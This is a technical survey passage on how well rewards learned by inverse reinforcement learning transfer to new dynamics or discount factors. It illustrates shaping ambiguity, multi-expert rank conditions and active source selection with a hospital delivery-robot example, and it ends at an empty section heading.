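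The feasible set is larger still if the expert always chooses optimally. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, showed that it then consists of every reward of the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a)$$

where ζ is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. An expert who always takes the ramp shows that the lift is no better, but not how much worse it is.

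Differences among the rewards that fit an expert's behavior don't matter as long as the task stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert give the same ranking of policies in the source task. If the expert is optimal and takes every optimal action some of the time, all the rewards that fit its behavior have the same best policies, but they may rank the other policies differently.

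### A lift that skips the lobby

Suppose that from a junction in the old building the robot can take a ramp straight to the ward, which takes five minutes, or a lift to a lobby, which takes three minutes and leaves a four-minute corridor to the ward. The true reward is minus the minutes, and γ is 1. Now add a shaping term with a potential of −10 in the lobby and zero elsewhere, and store the result as one number for each state and action:

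| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, from the junction | −5 | −5 |
| Lift, from the junction | −3 | −13 |
| Corridor, from the lobby | −4 | +6 |

The lift route totals −7 and the ramp −5 under both rewards. A soft-optimal robot with a temperature of 1 would take the ramp on 88% of its trips under either reward, so an observer could not tell the rewards apart, however many trips they watched.

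In the new building, the lift opens directly onto the ward. The true reward is now −3 for the lift and −5 for the ramp, so the robot should take the lift. The shaped reward is −13 for the lift and −5 for the ramp, so a planner that uses it takes the ramp and loses two minutes on every trip. In the old building, an extra +10 for leaving the lobby cancelled the extra −10 for going there. The new lift never reaches the lobby, so a robot that takes it still gets the −10 but not the +10.

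A smaller change to the lift causes a smaller error. If the new lift skips the lobby with probability *p* and the lobby's potential is Φ, the planner values the lift at

$$-7 + 4p + p\Phi$$

The true value is −7 + 4*p*, so the error is *p*Φ, the change in the dynamics multiplied by the size of the potential. When *p* is 1%, the ramp is better by 1.96, but a lobby potential of 200 would make the planner choose the lift. The old robot's behaviour fits a potential of 200 as well as it fits one of zero.

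The same problem arises in general. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for rewards defined on states and actions, a learner must know the reward up to a constant, not just up to shaping, to generalise to new dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this as both necessary and sufficient for exact transfer to any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning one that includes every small variation around at least one of its members.

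### Moving reward between possible next states

The problem remains even if the reward is attached to the whole move, including where the robot ends up. The deposit would then apply only to moves from the junction to the lobby, so a lift that goes straight to the ward would avoid it. But the lift never went straight to the ward in the old building, so the old behaviour is compatible with any reward for that move.

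Skalse and Abate call this second kind of freedom S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution under the dynamics *P* if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

One next state can get more reward and another less, as long as the average stays the same. Moves with zero probability can have any reward.

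Their example is a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to move right lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. A second gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor dries and the robot always goes where it aims, moving right still gives 1 under the first reward but gives −1 under the second, so a planner using the second goes left.

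Whether the leftover freedom does harm depends on how the reward is stored and on what changes:

| Difference between two feasible rewards | New dynamics | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping, stored for each move (*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Harmless | Can change the best action |
| Shaping, stored for each state and action | Can change the best action | Can change the best action |
| S′-redistribution | Can change the best action | Harmless |

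The discount factor matters because a potential cancels only if the discount on departure matches the one used to set the reward for arrival. Suppose the robot can go straight to the ward for a reward of 1, or stop at a charging point for a reward of 3 and then continue to the ward for no further reward. The old discount factor is 0.9. If the charging point has a potential of 100, going there earns 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 93 and leaving earns −100. At 0.9 the detour is still worth 93 − 90 = 3. At 0.95 it is worth 93 − 95 = −2, so the robot goes straight to the ward.

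### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Skalse and Abate turned these examples into theorems about all three standard models of the expert: the optimal one, the soft-optimal one with the ordinary value, and the soft-optimal one with the modified value. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even a single state, some rewards that produce the same policy in the source task have different best policies in the target task. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the robot's actions don't affect where it goes.

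They also measured how far apart such rewards can be, using a distance that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order and reaches its maximum of 1 when the orders are opposite. For any expert policy, the feasible set includes pairs of rewards whose distance in the target task is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

Even a tiny change in the dynamics can do this, for the same reason as the lobby potential of 200. If a redistribution *X* has no effect under the old dynamics but even a slight effect under the new ones, adding 1,000,000*X* to the true reward or subtracting it gives another feasible reward. Under the new dynamics, the *X* term outweighs the true reward in both cases, so the two resulting rewards rank the policies in nearly opposite orders. For a smaller change in the dynamics, a larger multiple of *X* has the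 same effect.

The theorems saying that IRL "cannot guarantee" transfer are about the worst reward in the feasible set. They show that even perfect knowledge of the old policy doesn't rule out a reward that would be disastrous in the new task. They don't show that an IRL method will return that reward, or that transfer usually fails. The feasible set also contains the true reward, which transfers perfectly. How often a real method returns a reward close to the true one depends on how it picks from the set, which these theorems don't address.

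The guarantee can also be restored if something besides the policy narrows the set of candidate rewards. In Skalse and Abate's example, the true reward is zero almost everywhere, and the learner searches for rewards of that kind. If the few remaining candidates agree in the target task, the learner will probably do well. But the true reward has to belong to the narrower set, and the learner has to return a reward from it.

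Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and action doesn't help much. No two such rewards differ by S′-redistribution, so the theorems about changed dynamics no longer apply as stated, but the lift example still applies because its rewards already had that form.

The hospital's two weights restrict the reward much more strongly. A reward built from minutes and wet metres can't include an arbitrary potential for each lobby and junction, so task A left only one number undetermined instead of one for every state. However, the two features have to cover everything the old robot's designers cared about.

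### When the new dynamics are close to the old

In the lift example the error was *p*Φ, so it stays small if *p* is small and Φ is bounded. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version of this for soft-optimal experts, using principal angles to measure how much the dynamics have changed.

A reward can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every pair of state and action. The shaping terms that are harmless under the old dynamics form a flat surface through the origin, and those that are harmless under the new dynamics form another, tilted relative to the first. Two planes in three-dimensional space have a single angle of tilt, but surfaces with more dimensions have several, called the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right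 angles to those already chosen, until none are left.

The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. The largest, $\theta_{\max}$, measures how far a shaping term from the old task can be from being a shaping term in the new one. It is zero if the dynamics don't change.

For a reward inferred from a single expert under the dynamics $P_0$ and used under the dynamics *P*, the transfer loss is at most

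$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\kappa},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\right\}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the expert falls short of optimal in the source task under the inferred reward. *D* is the greatest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible. η and κ are positive constants that depend on the MDP and on the entropy term in the objective. The loss includes that entropy term, and the planner in the target task must use it too.

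The proof follows the same logic as the lift example:

1. Ignore any difference between the inferred and true rewards that counts as shaping under the old dynamics. Since the expert is nearly optimal for the inferred reward, the rest of the difference is at most $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\kappa}$.
2. The part ignored may be as long as *D*. Under the new dynamics, at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$ of it is no longer shaping.
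3. The loss is at most the square of the total remaining difference, divided by 2η. Replacing the two lengths with twice the larger one gives the bound.

*D* separates this result from the impossibility theorems. Skalse and Abate allow potentials of any size, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require the learner to limit the rewards in advance. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a learner should always limit the size of the reward. Transfer also depends on allowing some loss, because exact transfer from one expert is impossible, even to dynamics very close to the old ones, unless the learner also reduces the number of dimensions in which rewards can vary.

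As a practical guarantee, the bound is weak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that $\sin\theta_{\max}$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|A|}}\;\lVert P_0 - P\rVert$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions and the last factor measures the size of the change in the dynamics. With 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 45. If the only change is that one lift skips the lobby with probability *p*, the last factor is *p*√2, so this formula is uninformative once *p* exceeds about 1.6%. The true angle may be much smaller, and anyone who knows both sets of dynamics can compute it directly.

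The constants are a bigger obstacle. With the usual entropy term, κ shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows, so $\hat\varepsilon$ must be tiny for the bound to be useful. The constants also get worse as the expert becomes more deterministic. Intuitively, a robot that almost never takes the lift gives little information about how bad the lift is. For an expert who always chooses optimally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to need further restrictions on the reward.

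### When the old policy and dynamics are only estimates

The hospital would have to estimate the old policy and the old dynamics from logs. Metelli and colleagues had already traced how such errors spread in the case of an optimal expert. For every reward *R* in the true feasible set, they proved, the estimated set contains some $\hat R$ with

$$|R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)| \le \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ wrongly attributed}] + \gamma\left|\sum_{s'}\left(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\right)V(s')\right|$$

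The first term appears only if the estimated expert policy includes an action the expert never takes. Correctly identifying one of the expert's actions in each state is enough to remove it. The second term comes from errors in the dynamics and is larger where the possible next states differ more in value.

They then bounded the effect on the target task. Combining their two inequalities gives a transfer loss of at most

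$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma')^2}\max_{s,a}|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|$$

where γ′ is the target's discount factor. At 0.9 the multiplier is 200, so an error of 0.01 per step could cost up to 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10. That is the worst case. Their finer bound weights each error by how often the optimal policies for the two rewards visit the state in question, so a mistake about a storeroom that neither policy enters costs nothing.

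Metelli and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that every reward feasible in the source task is also feasible in the target task. This amounts to assuming that the source task's ambiguity does no harm in the target task, which isn't true of the lift. They consider the assumption unavoidable when the learner sees only one optimal expert in one environment. Their result is best read as the error due to poor estimates, to which any error due to the ambiguity must be added.

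### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the lift example, the deposit added −10 to one action at the junction and nothing to the other. If the true reward is known to depend only on the robot's location, the learner can rule out such a deposit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Amin and colleagues (2017) with exploring this restriction. Fu and colleagues also made the reward term *g* in adversarial IRL a function of the state to rule out such deposits.

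The restriction works as follows. Two state-only rewards that explain the same soft-optimal policy must differ by

$$b(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,f(s') - f(s)$$

for some function *f* of the state. The left side doesn't involve the action, so the right side can't depend on it either. The expected value of *f* after a move must therefore be the same for every action available in a state. If one turn at a junction always leads to the lobby and another always leads to the ward, *f* must have the same value in both places.

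Each choice the robot has adds a constraint like this. Fu and colleagues require that chains of these constraints connect all the states, a condition they call decomposability. Then *f* is the same everywhere, *b* is a constant, and the inferred reward is correct up to that constant under any new dynamics. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition that also covers random dynamics. It amounts to requiring that only a constant *f* has the same expected next value under every action. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same condition applies when the reward may depend on actions but the learner sees two experts with different discount factors.

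The condition can fail in ordinary buildings. Suppose the robot starts each trip in a pharmacy and no action leads back there. Then *f* is unconstrained at the pharmacy, and the old policy provides no information about the reward for being there. This becomes a problem if a new building has a short cut through the pharmacy.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the requirement is nearly always met in large environments. They replace decomposability with the condition that $\bar P - I$ has rank |*S*| − 1 in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where $\bar P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and *I* is the identity matrix. Since the learner doesn't know $\bar P$, they model each row as drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions over states.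 As the number of states |*S*| grows, one singular value of $\bar P - I$ is zero and the others gather around 1, at distances of order |*S*|^(−1/4) or less, so the rank condition holds with high probability. They conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from the learning algorithms used, not from adversarial IRL itself.

There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the matrix averages over the expert's actions, so the condition doesn't test whether different actions lead to different places. In a building where every door leads to the same random choice of next room, no door is better than another, whatever the rooms are worth. Every state-only reward then produces the same behaviour, and the learner can infer nothing about the reward. Yet $\bar P - I$ can still have the required rank, so the condition isn't sufficient on its own. Second, the random model is unlike most physical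 environments. It lets the robot reach almost any state from any other in one step, whereas a robot in a corridor can reach only a few neighbouring positions. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles that block some moves, but their extension covers only a limited number of affected states, and in a real building nearly every state is affected.

The older condition on *f* is therefore the safer one to check, but it helps only if the reward depends on the state alone, which the hospital would have to establish in some other way.

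### Choosing one reward from many

Sometimes no restriction is available and the hospital still has to run the robot. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing approaches by how they deal with the many feasible rewards. Many methods return whichever feasible reward they happen to find, so success depends on luck. A more cautious method picks the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. This can be too conservative and hard to compute, and it requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise every policy's worst-case loss is infinite. Bayesian IRL and related methods minimise the average loss over the feasible rewards, under some weighting.

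The policy with the smallest average transfer loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. This is because the best possible value in the loss doesn't depend on which policy the planner chooses, and the policy's own value is linear in the reward. The planner therefore needs only one reward, the centroid of the feasible set.

The difficulty is how to weight the rewards. A common choice is to treat all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli proved that this favours certain experts before anyone has seen them act, because some policies are optimal for more of the rewards than others. They instead limit the value function and the amount by which each action falls short of the state's value, and weight the rewards within those limits equally. Every deterministic policy then has the same weight in the source task, and so does every soft-optimal policy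 that gives each action at least some minimum probability.

The centroid then has a very simple form. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for the alternatives in the states the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, it is

$$\bar R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

after rescaling. This follows from the formula for the feasible set. The weighting treats *V* and −*V* alike, so the terms in *V* average out to zero and only the logarithm of the policy is left. A learner can estimate it by counting the expert's actions, with no knowledge of the dynamics.

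The centroid is also the score that adversarial IRL reaches before it separates out the shaping term. Cao and colleagues note that treating *V* as constant amounts to assuming that the expert considers only the immediate reward. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a planner using the centroid will tend to repeat the expert's old actions wherever the new task allows. In the lift example, the centroid is −0.13 for the ramp and −2.13 for the lift, so the robot keeps taking the ramp in the new building, as it would if the hospital had copied its policy.

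The rule assumes that the learner has the right model of the expert and that equal weighting is a sensible way to represent ignorance. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that real experts' rewards follow this weighting, and they note that policies may not have equal weight in the target task. Averaging also ignores what people at the hospital already know. It treats the lobby as equally likely to be a good or a bad place for the robot, although any engineer would know that stopping there only wastes time.

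## What theory says more source tasks or target data add

If the hospital also has records of a second robot that worked in another building with the same reward, it can discard any candidate reward that doesn't explain both robots' behaviour.

### What two experts leave open

In the lift example, shaping the reward by subtracting 10 when the robot entered the lobby and adding 10 back when it left did not change the robot's behaviour. The hospital might also have records from a building where the lift opens directly onto the ward. A robot there with the true reward and a temperature of 1 takes the lift on 88% of its trips. It would take the lift on only 0.03% of them under the shaped reward, so a few trips are enough to rule that reward out.

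The two buildings together fix most of the reward. Write $r_R$, $r_L$ and $r_C$ for the rewards of the ramp, the lift and the corridor. The log-odds of taking the lift are −2 in the first building and 2 in the second, so

$$r_L + r_C - r_R = -2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_L - r_R = 2$$

Subtracting gives $r_C = -4$, the true value. The lift is worth 2 more than the ramp, but the hospital could still add the same arbitrary number to both without changing either robot's behaviour. This remaining ambiguity is a potential on the junction, which counts as shaping in both buildings. It is harmless as long as every trip starts at the junction.

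The same reasoning works in larger MDPs. Each soft-optimal expert narrows the reward to a set whose members differ only by shaping under that expert's dynamics. The true reward is in both sets, and any two rewards in the overlap differ by a term that is shaping under both experts' dynamics. A constant added to every reward is always such a term. If constants are the only such terms, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough for exact transfer to any new dynamics.

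Cao and colleagues call such a pair of tasks value-distinguishing. In their definition, two functions of the state, $V_1$ and $V_2$, can satisfy

$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s' \mid s,a)V_1(s') = V_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s' \mid s,a)V_2(s')$$

for every state and action only if at least one of them is constant. This is awkward to check because it concerns every possible pair of functions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with an equivalent calculation, the rank condition:

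$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

Here *n* is the number of states, *k* is the number of actions, and $P^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action *a* in source *i*. The rank is the number of independent columns. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, provided the learner knows both policies exactly.

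The number 2*n* − 1 comes from counting unknowns again. For each expert, the reward equals σ log π plus terms in that expert's unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal removes the reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action. With 1,000 junctions and four actions, there are 4,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values. No expert's behaviour can fix the constant, so the highest possible rank is 1,999.

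The surplus equations also provide a check. If the two robots had different rewards, the equations would usually have no solution, and the hospital would know that something was wrong. This check isn't possible with a single soft-optimal expert, because some reward always fits its policy.

In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum, so all of them passed the test. Random dynamics are unrealistically favourable, but the condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray.

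### What no number of experts can settle

Suppose the state includes the weather, which makes the entrance wet but can't be influenced by the robot. A reward that gives the robot an extra 5 on every sunny day produces the same behaviour as the same reward without the bonus, in every building and every climate. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this holds for any exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its present value. Customer demand and share prices are often modelled this way, so this ambiguity is common in economics.

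One of its examples is a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity changes for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but two firms with different levels of randomness in productivity give a rank of only 552. If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), observing the two firms is enough to determine all three weights exactly. No unknown constant is left over, because no choice of weights gives the same reward everywhere.

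The hospital often needs less than this. An unexplained bonus for sunny days does no harm in a new building if the robot can't influence the weather there either. Two sources are enough for a particular target if and only if watching a third expert in the target would not narrow down the reward any further. To test this, the hospital builds a similar matrix for all three tasks and checks whether its rank exceeds that of the two-source matrix by exactly *n*. The test requires the target's dynamics but no demonstrations from the target.

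Sometimes the two sources can be the same building. If one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the robot ends up in the same place whether it takes that action before or after any other, two experts with different discount factors are enough for transfer to any third discount factor.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In practice the learner has only estimates of the policies. Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the solution unless the equations are well conditioned. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example of what can happen when the equations are poorly conditioned.

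Suppose a robot is always either in a store room or on a ward, and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the ward. It can choose left or right. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the robot is equally likely to start in either place.

| Task | Probability that the robot is in the store room next |
|---|---|
| First source | 75%, whatever it does |
| Second source | 25%, or 25% + β if it chooses left in the store room |
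| Target | 100% if it chooses left in the store room, otherwise 0% |

In the first source, the robot's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random. In the second, choosing left in the store room makes the robot slightly more likely to stay there. If β is 1%, it chooses left there about 49.8% of the time.

If the sign of the reward were reversed, so that the robot lost 1 for every step on the ward, it would still choose at random in the first source, and in the second it would choose left in the store room about 50.2% of the time. Under the reversed reward, the second expert falls short of optimal by only about 0.0001. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of visits to the store room, even though the rank condition holds whenever β is above zero.

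In the target, left keeps the robot in the store room and right takes it to the ward permanently. At each step, a robot in the store room has a 79% chance of leaving with the true reward and a 4% chance with the reversed reward. The transfer loss is about 4.81, where the best possible value is about 16.2 (both include the bonus for randomness). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's printed formula for the target sends the robot to the store room only if it chooses left on the ward. This is probably a misprint, because it would give a loss of about 1.1, while the version in the table reproduces their 4.81.

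In both sources, the robot's choices have almost no effect on where it goes, so almost the same changes to the reward count as shaping. This is true even though the robot spends most of its time in the store room in one source and on the ward in the other. Two buildings can therefore differ greatly in layout or traffic and still leave nearly the same ambiguity about the reward.

Errors in the estimated dynamics add to the problem. Rank is very sensitive to noise, so a pair of tasks that fails the condition can easily appear to pass once someone estimates the dynamics from data. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a stricter test based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from failing. If each estimated transition table is within ε of the true one, that value must exceed

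$$\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$$

or about 2.5ε with four actions and discount factors of 0.9. Passing this test shows that the true dynamics satisfy the rank condition. However, so do the true dynamics in the store-room example, so the learner also needs to know by how much they satisfy it.

### How different the two sources are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, the same tool they used for a single source. The smallest angle is always zero, but the second-smallest, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward, the transfer loss under any target dynamics is at most

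$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\kappa\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and κ are the same kind of constants as before.

The proof is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Each expert confines the inferred reward to a narrow strip around a line through the true reward, so the inferred reward must lie where the two strips overlap. The overlap is a small square if the strips cross at right angles, but a long, thin diamond if they are nearly parallel. A reward at one end of the diamond can be far from the true reward, as the reversed reward in the store-room example is. Reducing $\theta_2$ from 90° to 10° multiplies the bound by about 66, and reducing it to 1° multiplies it by about 6,600.

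The bound for one source task improves as the source becomes more like the target. The bound for two sources doesn't depend on the target, and it improves as the sources become less like each other. A hospital with records from one building should therefore be most confident about reusing the reward in a similar building. If it can collect a second set of records, it should look for a building where the robot's choices have different consequences than in the first, even if that building is unlike the target.

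But the bound assumes that both experts have the same reward, which becomes less plausible the more the buildings differ. A children's hospital might have very different routes and put more weight on keeping the corridors quiet. A pair of sources whose angles look ideal could then produce a precise but wrong estimate of the reward, unless someone checks whether any single reward fits both.

The guarantee is also very weak. With the usual entropy term, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, just two of the factors in η and κ multiply the bound by about 8 × 10^15. No realistic number of demonstrations could make $\hat\varepsilon$ small enough to compensate. Using a different measure of randomness, Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential growth with the planning horizon, but the constants remain large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these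 are worst-case figures and that better ones may exist. For now, the theorem is more useful for choosing between pairs of sources than for predicting the loss.

### Learning from corrections

The hospital could also let the robot start work and correct it when it makes a mistake. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The agent knows the part of the person's reward that is specific to each task, such as a bonus for delivering laundry, but has to learn the part that is the same in every task, such as a dislike of wet floors.

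In each task the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing. When the agent has no say in the tasks, it can proceed as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every set of weights still considered possible.
2. Act optimally for the weights at its centre.
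3. After a correction, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which the agent's policy would have been better than the person's, measured relative to the centre.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continue.

Every correction shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, and a small region next to the true weights always survives. The corrections therefore have to stop. With *d* weights, each between −1 and 1, the agent makes at most

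$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. For two weights and an ε of 0.1, on a scale where the unknown part of the reward contributes between −1 and 1 to a policy's value, that is 48 mistakes, however many tasks the agent meets and even if an adversary chooses them. Ten weights raise the limit to about 1,060. Amin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than a number of mistakes proportional to *d* log(1/ε), so the number of weights matters whatever the method.

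An agent that has stopped making mistakes may still not know the reward. If it gets the same task every time, it can keep repeating the first correction and learn nothing else about the reward. The bound only limits the total number of mistakes, including any the agent makes later on unfamiliar tasks. Amin and colleagues show that if the agent reaches a point where no possible task could produce another mistake, it has identified the weights to within ε. But it can't ensure that it reaches that point when someone else chooses the tasks.

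The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not how bad they are. A hospital could tolerate 48 slow deliveries but not 48 collisions. Someone also has to notice each mistake. In a version where the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the person must judge every action and take over from the state where the agent went wrong, because a new demonstration from the start might never reach that state. The limit on mistakes in this version grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

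An agent that can design its own tasks learns much faster. In Amin and colleagues' method, the agent gives the expert a choice in every state between staying there forever and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. By changing the known part of the reward, the agent can test whether each state's unknown reward is above or below a chosen threshold. One demonstration tests all the states at once and halves the range of possible rewards for each. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations locate every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

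### Choosing the next source task

A hospital can't build such artificial tasks, but it may be able to choose which of its existing buildings to record next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for making this choice. The learner has a list of source tasks that share a reward but differ in their dynamics. In each round it picks a task, observes one or more demonstrations and updates its estimate of the weights.

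They measure the information in a task by how strongly the expert's policy responds to small changes in the weights. For the choice between two routes at a temperature of 1, the information from one trip about a given change is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

where *p* is the probability of taking the dry route and Δ is the effect of the change on the dry route's advantage. In task A, raising $w_1$ by 1 and $w_2$ by 0.5 had no effect on the choice, so the information about that change is zero, however many trips the hospital records. In task B, the same change lowers the dry route's advantage by 1.5. The robot goes dry there 60% of the time, so each trip provides 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.54. If it went dry on 99.9% of trips, *p*(1 − *p*) would be only 0.001, and the same trip would provide almost nothing. The most useful tasks are ones where the expert's choice is in doubt and depends on a combination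 of weights that earlier demonstrations left open.

To compare tasks, the learner looks for the change *v* about which a new demonstration would add most relative to what it already has:

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_P$ is the information in a task with dynamics *P*, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the total after *k* rounds. The maximum covers only changes that at least one task on the list can detect. Suppose the hospital has recorded 90 trips in A and 10 in B. This information gain is then 1/90 for A and 1/10 for B, so the hospital should record the next trip in B.

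The information depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it begins with a warm-up in which it visits the tasks in rotation. It then calculates each task's information gain from its current estimate of the weights and always picks the task with the largest gain. Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the transfer loss in any task on the list is at most that task's information gain multiplied by a factor that measures the remaining uncertainty. The learner therefore always picks the task with the weakest guarantee.

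With *N* demonstrations in total, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss in every task on the list is at most about

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N}$$

$d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that are detectable from the listed tasks. $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this bound. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier analysis, halving the bound required four times as many demonstrations.

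The number of tasks affects only the length of the warm-up. If only one task in a hundred provided new information, a learner that kept visiting the tasks in rotation would use most of its demonstrations on redundant ones. The bound for such a learner grows with the number of tasks.

For a target that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink as *N* grows. This term is a bias from changes to the weights that affect behaviour in the target but not in any source. If no building on the list has a ramp and the new one does, the hospital could record a million trips without learning what the robot should give up to avoid a ramp. The size of the bias depends on how much the best policy in the target responds to the missing weights and on how large those weights could be. Only a new source with ramps, or outside knowledge about them, would reduce it.

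The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. If the expert is not soft-optimal, the bound gains an error term proportional to how far the expert falls short. The guarantee also requires a long enough warm-up, but the learner can't calculate the required length because it depends on the true reward weights. That length seems much longer than necessary in practice, since the method did well with no warm-up in Villin and colleagues' simulations.

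### Using data from the target task

Before the new robot starts work, the hospital might record some test drives in the new building. These show where each action leads, but they include no rewards or expert demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine such data with demonstrations from the source task.

The obvious method is to infer the reward from the source, then treat it as given when solving the target task. Hao and colleagues compare this sequential method with a coupled one, which estimates the source reward and the target values together. Both methods first resolve the ambiguity in the reward by assumption, for instance by fixing the reward of one action in every state, as economists do. The comparison concerns the estimation errors that remain.

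An example with a single unknown shows the difference. Suppose a value *q* in the source should satisfy *q* = 1 + 0.9*q*, so the right answer is 10, but the fitting procedure stops early at 10.5. The Bellman residual is the amount by which the fitted value fails to satisfy its own equation, which here is 1 + 9.45 − 10.5 = −0.05. The sequential method doesn't use the residual, so it carries the error of 0.5 into the target reward. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives −0.5, which is the correction needed. Hao and colleagues prove that solving the two sets of equations together has the same effect, to a first approximation, as adding this correction to the target equation, so it doesn't have to be calculated separately.

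The correction can't fix an error in the equation itself. If the learner misestimates the source dynamics and uses 0.89 instead of 0.9, the same calculation moves the estimate from 10.5 to 9.09, which is the exact solution to the wrong equation and leaves an error of about 0.9. In the general result, errors in the estimated source dynamics and errors from having too little target data affect both methods equally, but the sequential method also has an error proportional to the source residual.

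Coupling should therefore help most when the source fit is poor, and in Hao and colleagues' simulations the gains were largest when demonstrations were scarce. It won't give better results in every sample, because the learner has a larger problem to solve. It also needs source data from the states and actions that matter in the target. The hospital may not have such data if the new robot will spend its time in places the old one rarely visited.

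Coupling also doesn't give a faster guaranteed rate. For both methods, the general bound on the loss falls only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both the source and the target. With unlimited data, the two methods arrive at the same policy. If the hospital fixed the wrong reward for the reference action, that policy can be wrong, and more test drives won't correct it.

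## Errors that come from misreading the earlier decision-maker

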